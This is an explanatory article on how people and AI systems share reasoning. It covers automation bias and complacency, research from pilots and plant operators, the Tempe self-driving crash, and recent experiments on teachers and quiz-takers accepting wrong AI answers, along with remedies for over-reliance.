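# Human-AI teams on hard problems: how the reasoning is divided and who checks whom

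## What it means for a person and an AI to share reasoning

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to solving the same problem. Doctors get suggested diagnoses from such systems, programmers get code, data analysts get finished analyses and mathematicians get candidate proofs. Pilots and hospital staff were working with automated aids decades before the current systems, and much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong comes from research on that work. Usually the system produces an answer and the person decides whether to use it. Checking an answer takes a different skill from solving the problem, because a wrong answer from a capable system can look much like a right one.

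### Five ways to divide a diagnosis

Suppose a patient comes to a hospital with a fever, a cough and a swollen leg. The doctor has notes, blood results and a chest scan, and the hospital has an AI system that can read all three. Pneumonia would explain the fever and the cough, but a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lung would also explain the swollen leg, and it can kill quickly.

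The hospital could let the AI name a diagnosis and have the doctor review it. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, calls this "AI-first assistance". The person sees the case and the AI's answer together, then accepts or overrules the answer. This may save the doctor time, but if the screen shows "pneumonia", she starts from that diagnosis and never finds out what she would have thought without it. Checking the answer properly also takes time, effort and knowledge. She would have to open the scan and look for a clot herself, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis.

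The doctor can also write the diagnosis herself and have the AI review it for anything in the folder that her answer leaves unexplained, such as the leg. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that does this for published research papers written by people. The checker lists possible mistakes, and for a sample of the papers, other people check which of those mistakes are real. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* describes a similar-looking arrangement, "AI-follow assistance", in which the person commits to a first answer, sees the AI's own answer, and can then revise hers. The AI doesn't review her reasoning, so if the two answers differ, she still has to work out which is better.

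The doctor and the AI could also each answer without seeing the other's work. A rule would then combine their answers, such as averaging them if they are numbers or calling in a second doctor if they disagree. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may rest on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions, and that two correlated errors do not confirm each other. If the nurse who admitted the patient forgot to write down the swollen leg, the doctor and the AI may both wrongly settle on pneumonia because the record they relied on was incomplete.

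Routing sends each whole case to either the person or the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives people the items on which the AI is less confident. This saves a lot of work when the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. It fails badly when the AI is confident and wrong, because the doctor then never sees the patient with the clot.

Finally, the hospital could split the diagnosis into parts. The AI condenses ten years of notes into a page and measures the scan. The doctor examines the leg, talks to the patient and puts the findings together. In principle, each does what they do best. The handovers are the weak points, because if the summary omits last month's surgery, the doctor may not be able to tell from reading it that anything is missing.

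The evidence on shared reasoning is mostly about people who receive an answer and have to judge it. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, a review of articles up to June 2023, counted 131 sequences of interaction. The AI's answer came before the person's in 67 of them and after it in 28. In nine, one party could delegate the decision to the other, and the review mentions a single case in which the experimenters averaged two independent answers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that only three of more than a hundred experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance. In over 95% of the systems they collected, a person made the final decision after input from the AI.

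There is also no agreed list of arrangements. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sorts them by autonomy and initiative, and *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) by who initiates, who supports and who decides. These categories are more useful for describing who is in charge than for working out who would have noticed the clot.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Suppose the hospital chooses the usual arrangement, in which the AI proposes a diagnosis and the doctor reviews it. The AI writes "pneumonia" and the doctor agrees, but the patient has a clot. The doctor has made an error of commission by following wrong advice. Now suppose the AI only marks dangerous findings on scans. It marks nothing on this patient's scan, the doctor looks no further, and the clot goes untreated. The doctor has made an error of omission by missing what the AI did not flag.

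The difference matters for anyone designing a check. Wrong advice at least puts a claim on the screen, and the doctor can hold the claim against the scan. With missing advice there is no claim to examine, and she has to decide on her own to search a picture that nothing has drawn her attention to. (Usage varies. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article that develops a questionnaire on the subject, counts failing to act on an accurate signal as an omission, which is nearly the opposite situation.)

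Both errors can come from automation bias, in which a person relies on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. They may then follow the machine when it is wrong, or assume all is well when it raises no alert. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes the full formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both errors and describes the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

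Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for a while. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, she monitors it less than some norm requires, and failures result. The norm is hard to set without some idea of how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does. A doctor who only glances at the output of a system that errs once in ten thousand cases may be using her time sensibly, but she would be complacent if it erred once in ten.

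Complacency and automation bias overlap, and researchers distinguish them differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposes one model for both. A workable distinction is that complacency concerns how closely a person watches, and automation bias concerns what she takes as evidence. A doctor could give every patient a full ten minutes and still show automation bias if she spends that time reading the AI's explanation and never opens the scan.

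*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe outcomes, regardless of the person's state of mind. A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis has over-relied on it, even if they studied the scan for an hour first.

### An invented example: 100 problems

In this invented example, an AI and a doctor judge from 100 patient files whether each patient has a clot, and a later test has settled every case. The AI gets 80 right. The doctor, working alone, gets 70 right: 62 of the 80 that the AI gets right and 8 of the 20 that it gets wrong. She then goes through the files again with the AI's answers in view and gets 80 right: 76 of the 80 that the AI got right and 4 of the 20 that it got wrong.

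| | Right, of the 80 the AI gets right | Right, of the 20 the AI gets wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Doctor alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Doctor with the AI's answers in view | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Perfect choice between the two independent answers | 80 | 8 | 88 |

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. This is augmentation, which means the person does better with the AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues use the term "synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. This team does not achieve synergy, because the hospital would get the same 80% by using the AI's answers without the doctor.

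Working alone, the doctor is right on eight files that the AI gets wrong, and the AI is right on 18 that the doctor gets wrong. Complementarity means that the person and the AI make different mistakes like these, so combining their answers could beat the better of the two alone. Someone who always knew which of the two independent answers to trust would get 88 files right. Both are wrong on the other 12, so choosing between their answers can't help there.

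Some authors use "complementarity" to mean the gain a team achieves rather than its potential for gain. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as something an interaction either achieves or does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) writes the condition as L(team) < min{L(AI), L(human)}, where L is the loss, a measure of error. In this sense, the doctor and the AI in the example have no complementarity, since the team only ties with the AI.

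The ceiling of 88 depends on how the doctor's mistakes overlap with the AI's, as well as on their accuracy scores. A doctor who is right on 70 files and an AI that is right on 80 could have a ceiling anywhere from 80 to 100. It is 80 if the AI also gets right every file she gets right, and 100 if she is right on all 20 of the AI's failures. If her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would get 70% of those 20, which is 14, and the ceiling would be 94. She gets only 8 because the files that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for her too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows formally that accuracy alone does not guarantee that a team can gain, and that the correlation between the partners' errors plays a large part. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a team can do better than both partners only if the AI, as it improves, becomes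 strong enough to help the person before it becomes strong enough to replace her. The more the two overlap, the narrower that window gets.

### What a total of 80 leaves out

The catch rate is the share of the items the AI gets wrong on which the person ends with the right answer. On the 20 files the AI gets wrong, the doctor is right on 8 (40%) when she works alone and 4 (20%) when she sees the AI's answers. Seeing the wrong answers therefore makes her miss at least four files she would otherwise have got right. Her total still rises because the AI is right on four times as many files as it gets wrong, and she gains 14 correct answers on those.

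If a hospital wants more correct diagnoses than its doctors make alone, the total is the right measure, and the AI is a success. But if the doctor is there to stop the AI's mistakes, the total doesn't show how well that works. Three reviewers can all score 80 while catching very different numbers of errors. One accepts everything, keeping all 80 right answers and catching none of the 20 errors. The doctor in the example keeps 76 right answers and catches 4 errors (20%). A third, more suspicious reviewer keeps 68 and catches 12 (60%). If a missed clot does far more harm than an unnecessary treatment, the hospital should strongly prefer the third reviewer, at least where the AI's errors are mostly missed clots. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the total also hid differences in error-catching when people rated AI outputs with AI help.

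Measures of how far people follow the AI do not help much here. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ones, switch fraction (how often people change their first answer to the AI's) and weight of advice (how far they move towards it). Both go up when people correct their own mistakes and also when they give up a right answer for a wrong one.

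Even over-reliance can be counted in more than one way. In the example, the doctor ends up agreeing with a wrong AI answer on 16 files, and the plain definition counts all 16 as over-reliance. But she might well have got most of them wrong without the AI, in which case it made no difference. According to Raees and Papangelis, a newer approach from Schemmer and colleagues therefore leaves out cases where the person's first answer and the AI's are both wrong. If the four AI errors she caught were all among the eight files she could solve alone, the newer approach counts four cases of over-reliance instead of 16. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the plain approach, ten the newer one and two a third, so over-reliance figures from different experiments may not measure the same thing. The newer approach also requires the person to write down an answer before seeing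 the AI's, which doctors in a working hospital may not have time to do.

A catch rate reported alone can also mislead. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who reverses every AI answer catches all 20 errors but ruins all 80 right answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Results from such tasks usually include false alarms as well as hits. The paper also separates monitoring from intervention, which matters when a question has more than two possible answers. The doctor may see that "pneumonia" cannot be right and still not find the clot. The catch rate counts that as a miss because she did not reach the right answer.

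If the AI's accuracy is *p*, the reviewer keeps a share *k* of its right answers, and her catch rate is *c*, then the team's accuracy is *pk* + (1 − *p*)*c*. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. The team beats the AI alone only when the reviewer repairs more answers than she spoils, that is, when (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *p*(1 − *k*). This gets harder as the AI improves. A reviewer who spoils 5% of the AI's right answers has to catch 20% of its errors to break even when the AI is right 80% of the time, and 95% of its errors when it is right 95% of the time.

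## Pilots and operators: how automation complacency was found

Engineers and psychologists studying industrial plants and cockpits found that a reviewer can catch a smaller share of a machine's errors simply because the machine is usually right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the work left to people after engineers automate a plant. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also monitor the machine. Operators usually have little to do, but when something goes wrong, they have to take over a process that is already behaving strangely. This requires more skill than usual, and they have had less practice than operators who run a plant by hand.

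In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves the plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. A once-skilled operator who has only watched for a long time may start to overshoot again, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had built up under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

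It also takes time to find out what a plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm must decide with much less information.

Bainbridge also cites vigilance research which found that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject. In Bainbridge's words, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." As a partial remedy, she suggested that the computer work by methods and at a pace the operator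 can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, but later observations of pilots fit its claims about lost skill. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled but performed every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. The study doesn't show automation was the cause, because airline policies and long-haul flying also reduce practice. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) covers research suggesting that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

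Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

### The 1993 monitoring experiment

Bainbridge had claimed that operators stop monitoring a machine effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this in two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

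Each person sat at a simulated cockpit and did two jobs by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks. A computer did a third job, watching four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one meter shifted from its normal position. Usually the computer lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

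For one group, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some people in this group and 9 for the rest. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the computer's misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up.

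The researchers had predicted this result, reasoning that people form an early, fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way. They could also rule out some simpler explanations. The two groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand, and the variable-reliability group did not neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the meters.

Within the constant-reliability group, people whose computer missed seven faults in each block were not significantly better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. But with 24 people spread over four versions of the experiment, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

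Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people had only the meters to monitor, they caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. So the problem in this simulation was competition for attention, not an inability to see the faults. This is weak evidence against Bainbridge's half-hour limit, though, because faults came more than once a minute in the simulation, while a person in a well-run plant might wait months for one.

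### Missed events and wrong instructions

The meter task tested only errors of omission. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that also tested errors of commission by having the machine give wrong instructions.

Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and displayed what to do about them. There were 100 events, such as passing a point on the map or a gauge entering its red zone. The aid was right about 88, missed six and was wrong about six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could check it with little more than a glance.

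Of the six events that the aid did not announce, students without an aid missed 0.18 on average, and students with one missed 2.44. The unaided students therefore responded to 97% of these events and the aided students to 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided students, which doesn't match the average in her results.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

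But the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The example of the invented doctor and her 100 files follows the same pattern. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and about six fewer on the other 12. Subtracting the scores shows that they handled 5.6 of those 12 events correctly, less than half of the unaided students' 11.8.

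Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so it matters whether professionals make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which both kinds of error were possible. The pilots made them too. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so pilots' own accounts are poor evidence of what they checked.

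### Training, colleagues and accountability

The obvious remedies had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together. As before, the aid failed silently six times and gave six wrong instructions. She told some crews that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

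Adding a second crew member, using the word "Verify" and telling people that they must verify made no significant difference to either kind of error. Only the lesson about the errors themselves helped significantly. It reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. The second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, which may partly explain the result for pairs. But a second reviewer in a hospital or a software company usually has other work too.

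Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may exist simply because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts show both complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Skitka's lesson did cut one type of error by about a third, but crews who had taken it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. A hospital that relies on a training course to make its doctors catch an AI's errors should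 expect many errors to get through.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2019 report that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

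The board also listed failings at Uber that contributed to the crash, including poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked how operators behaved on the road.

One crash can't show how common complacency is, and people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. But the operator had the kind of job Bainbridge warned about. She had to watch a system that usually worked without her, then take control within seconds. Bainbridge had written that failures that fast need a reliable automatic response, and that designers who can't provide one shouldn't build the system if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

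### When checking less is sensible

Checking less can be a sensible use of attention, as with the doctor who only glances at the output of a very reliable system. How rare failures must be to justify this depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed failure would do.

Suppose a check takes £2 worth of an operator's time and always finds any fault, and a missed fault costs £1,000. If the machine fails once in 1,000 readings, skipping the check costs an average of £1 per reading, so the operator is right to skip it. If the machine fails once in 200 readings, skipping costs £5 on average and she should check. The break-even point is one failure in 500. More generally, a check is worth making when *f* × *d* × *m* is greater than *c*, where *f* is the failure rate, *d* is the chance that the check finds a fault, *m* is the cost of a miss and *c* is the cost of the check.

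But the operator has to guess some of these numbers. If the true failure rate is one in 200, there is a 37% chance that she sees no failures in her first 200 readings, and she could reasonably conclude that the machine is safer than it is. Once she stops checking, she also stops finding the failures that would show that she was wrong, at least until one does visible damage. A programmer who checks a coding agent less after a run of successes faces the same problem.

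She may also misjudge the cost of a miss, or bear only part of it. If a missed fault costs the company £1,000 but her only the equivalent of £100, checking isn't worthwhile to her until the machine fails once in 50 readings. In Tempe, a pedestrian suffered most from the missed failure.

Wrong guesses about the failure rate don't explain everything, however. Skitka's students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. They believed it was less reliable than it was, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. (Her table of correlations suggests that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, although her text reads it the other way round.)

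The 1993 experiment is also some evidence against the idea that people were just using their attention sensibly. If the constant-reliability group had ignored the meters to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, they should have done those tasks better, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. The sample was small and the researchers had told people to focus on those tasks, so a sensible trade-off remains possible. Still, people seem to have given up a lot of detection for little or no gain on the other tasks.

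The calculation is probably most useful to the people who design the checks. They can measure the failure rate by having someone thoroughly check a sample of cases, instead of relying on each operator's impression. They can also make checking cheaper. If the £2 check cost 20p, it would be worth making even when the machine failed only once in 5,000 readings. Making the machine fail more often to keep people alert is riskier because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting it.

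## Teachers and quiz-takers: accepting wrong answers from an AI, and attempts to prevent it

People in the 1993 monitoring experiment became less watchful as a machine with constant reliability kept working. Many people now check the output of an AI whose record they don't know, and experiments with teachers and quiz-takers suggest that they still often leave its errors uncorrected.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

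Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that the grade came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

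Checking was about as easy as it could be, because a list next to the work marked every answer as correct or incorrect. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off the fair grade.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from the AI. Goulas and colleagues report this difference as 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. By either measure, the label had a moderate effect. The larger problem was that teachers left roughly half of an obvious error uncorrected, whether the grade came from a colleague or the AI.

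When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair grade with a colleague's grade and 1.81 with the AI's. They corrected lenient grades from both sources less well than harsh ones. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect of the label as large as the one for harsh grades, but a direct comparison found that the AI label mattered more when the grade was harsh. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, opens with the general claim that people are less likely to correct mistakes they think an AI made, but the experiment supports this only for harsh grades.

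Goulas and colleagues suggest that the direction of the error matters because strictness looks like competence to teachers, so they let a strict AI's grade stand but give a generous AI no such credit. After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness and two other qualities. In the researchers' analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades.

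One problem with this explanation is that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, and harshness only narrowed the difference. If teachers leave a grade alone because they think the grader is able, they should have corrected the AI's harsh grades more than a colleague's. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. Perhaps teachers expect a machine to apply the rules strictly, so they accept its low grades as following the rules but put a colleague's down to a bad day. Some teachers commented that an AI can't take account of a student's illness or home life, but the experiment didn't test this idea.

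The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, widening the gap by about half a point in each group. The researchers found no clear effect among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The margins of error for some of these groups overlap, so the evidence that they differ is weak. But these results give a school no reason to expect better checking of an AI's grades if it picks its most technically confident teachers for the job.

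These teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade; nearly half did use AI tools at least weekly, but to prepare lessons. Each teacher saw only one grade, so whatever made them defer must have predated the study, and can't have been complacency from watching this system succeed.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The teachers had to enter a grade, but in many jobs a person can decline to answer. A doctor who says "I don't know yet" may order a test that finds a blood clot. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still use this option when an AI answer is available.

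In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, gets them wrong almost every time. The results therefore show what people do when a wrong AI answer is available, not how accurate AI systems are in general. Some newer models often got most of the questions right.

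In the first experiment, people without an AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult one declined 6%. When the researchers repeated it with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last of them, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it:

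| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

(The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

If people had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would still have got at least 27% right. They got 7% right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they knew or could have guessed. Under the payment rule, an average person who saw the AI's answers would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone who didn't see them and nothing for someone who declined every question.

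People also felt surer of their answers. The one experiment that measured confidence found an average of 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and 38 and 74 when there was. (Press figures need some care here. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* puts the fall from 44% to 3% next to accuracy and confidence figures from other experiments.)

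Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right could reasonably expect it to get these right too, and nothing after each question showed that it hadn't. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether an AI that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much. If it does, the reduction would matter much less on most questions but just as much on the few the AI gets wrong.

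### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people with an AI that gave both right and wrong answers to look for "cognitive surrender". This is their term for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest.

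Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

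People asked the chatbot about roughly half the puzzles. When they asked, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and 32% of those it was set to answer incorrectly.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. It covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask for help, which may have been the ones they found hardest. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so many of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, because the researchers randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

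If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, its users solved about 51% overall, slightly more than people working alone. As in the example of the hypothetical doctor and her 100 files, the total was better but the catch rate was lower. The chatbot's users were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the other users.

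People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to. This is consistent with the idea that people reject a wrong answer when they can work out the right one. A reviewer who couldn't solve the problem alone has little to compare the AI's answer with.

### When the AI repeats the person's own mistake

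In these puzzles, the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. Someone who thinks of "10 cents" and then reads it on the screen may feel that a second source has confirmed it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this correlation neglect. Zewe (2026), writing about that research for MIT's news service in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes it as counting shared evidence twice.

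An invented case shows the size of the mistake. A doctor sees a shadow on a scan and thinks pneumonia is four times as likely as a clot (80%). The AI also answers "pneumonia". If its answer rested on separate evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI was reacting to the same shadow in the same way, its answer adds nothing and the doctor should stay at 80%. She might reasonably decide not to examine the patient's leg at 94%, but she should examine it at 80% because a clot can kill quickly.

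Usually the overlap is somewhere between these extremes, and she doesn't know how large it is, so the AI's agreement isn't a good reason to stop checking. Disagreement would give her a reason to look again, but if they share a mistake, she has no such reason and may end up surer of the wrong diagnosis than she was before she asked.

The researchers suggest that software could show the AI's uncertainty when its agreement is likely to mislead, and prompt the doctor to look for other information. They derive this idea from a mathematical model of how people combine evidence. They did run a test in a separate part of their work, on people who trust the AI too much or too little, using questions on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), adjusting people's trust raised the team's score by 2.6 percentage points,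 and people had tended to use the AI less than they should have.

This result is the opposite of what the film questions and the puzzles seem to show, and it is not the only one. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a fact-checking experiment in which people used an AI too little, mainly because they overrated their own information.

The results are easier to reconcile given how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong almost always in the film experiments and about half the time in the puzzles, far more often than any system a company would choose to deploy. Such experiments have many chances to record over-reliance and few to record under-reliance. With a more accurate AI, the balance reverses, and a person who stubbornly trusts herself loses more than one who gives in too easily. These experiments show that people often accept wrong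 answers, but not whether a hospital's doctors should trust their AI less.

### The price of making people more suspicious

A remedy for over-reliance can easily make people doubt right answers too. The doctor in the invented example keeps 95% of the AI's right answers and catches 20% of its errors. Suppose a warning makes her catch 40% of the errors but keep only 90% of the right answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her accuracy stays at 80%, because the extra catches and the extra mistakes cancel out. If the AI is right 95% of the time, her accuracy falls from about 91% to about 88%, even though she catches twice as many errors.

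A trial of any remedy therefore has to count both kinds of mistake, and the design of *EduPanel* (2026) makes this possible. Twelve experts rated teaching videos by themselves, then rated them again while looking at an AI's scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of those scores with errors that an expert could detect from the video, and kept 80 that were correct. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. A hospital could test its doctors in much the same way, using old cases with known outcomes.

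### A first guess and a pause

An early idea was to make people think before they could accept an AI's answer, for instance by requiring a first guess or delaying the AI's suggestion. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) started from evidence that explaining an AI's advice does not seem to reduce over-reliance and may even increase it. They argued that people rarely think analytically about the advice and concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

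A first guess has an obvious benefit, because a wrong suggestion then has to compete with an answer the person has already worked out.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer probably leads people to rely on it too little. Research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even where meeting in the middle would be more accurate. A doctor who has written down "pneumonia" may stick with it even when the AI correctly identifies a clot. Guessing first doesn't help with correlation neglect either, and might make it worse, because an AI that repeats the guess seems to confirm it. Medical trials would need to test whether doctors do better by answering before the AI or after it.

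Giving people more time may not help them reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave ran a second experiment in which some of 485 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. On the puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, 47% of people with unlimited time were right, against 33% of those with the time limit. With the chatbot, people with unlimited time followed its right answers more often (80% against 67%), but they followed its wrong answers about as often (75% against 72%). The researchers found no reliable sign that time pressure changed how well people told good advice from bad.

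Based on these figures, extra time may reduce under-reliance but does little about over-reliance, which is the problem a designer who adds a delay hopes to fix. Having more time is not quite the same as having to wait, though. A person who must wait before seeing the answer might start solving the problem, while someone who already has the answer on the screen can spend the time rereading it.

### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

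The simplest remedy is a line of text telling people that the AI can make mistakes. This warning applies equally to every answer, so a reader who can't tell good answers from bad can only ignore it or become more suspicious of all of them, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Skitka's crews saw the word "Verify" next to both right and wrong instructions, and it had no significant effect on them.

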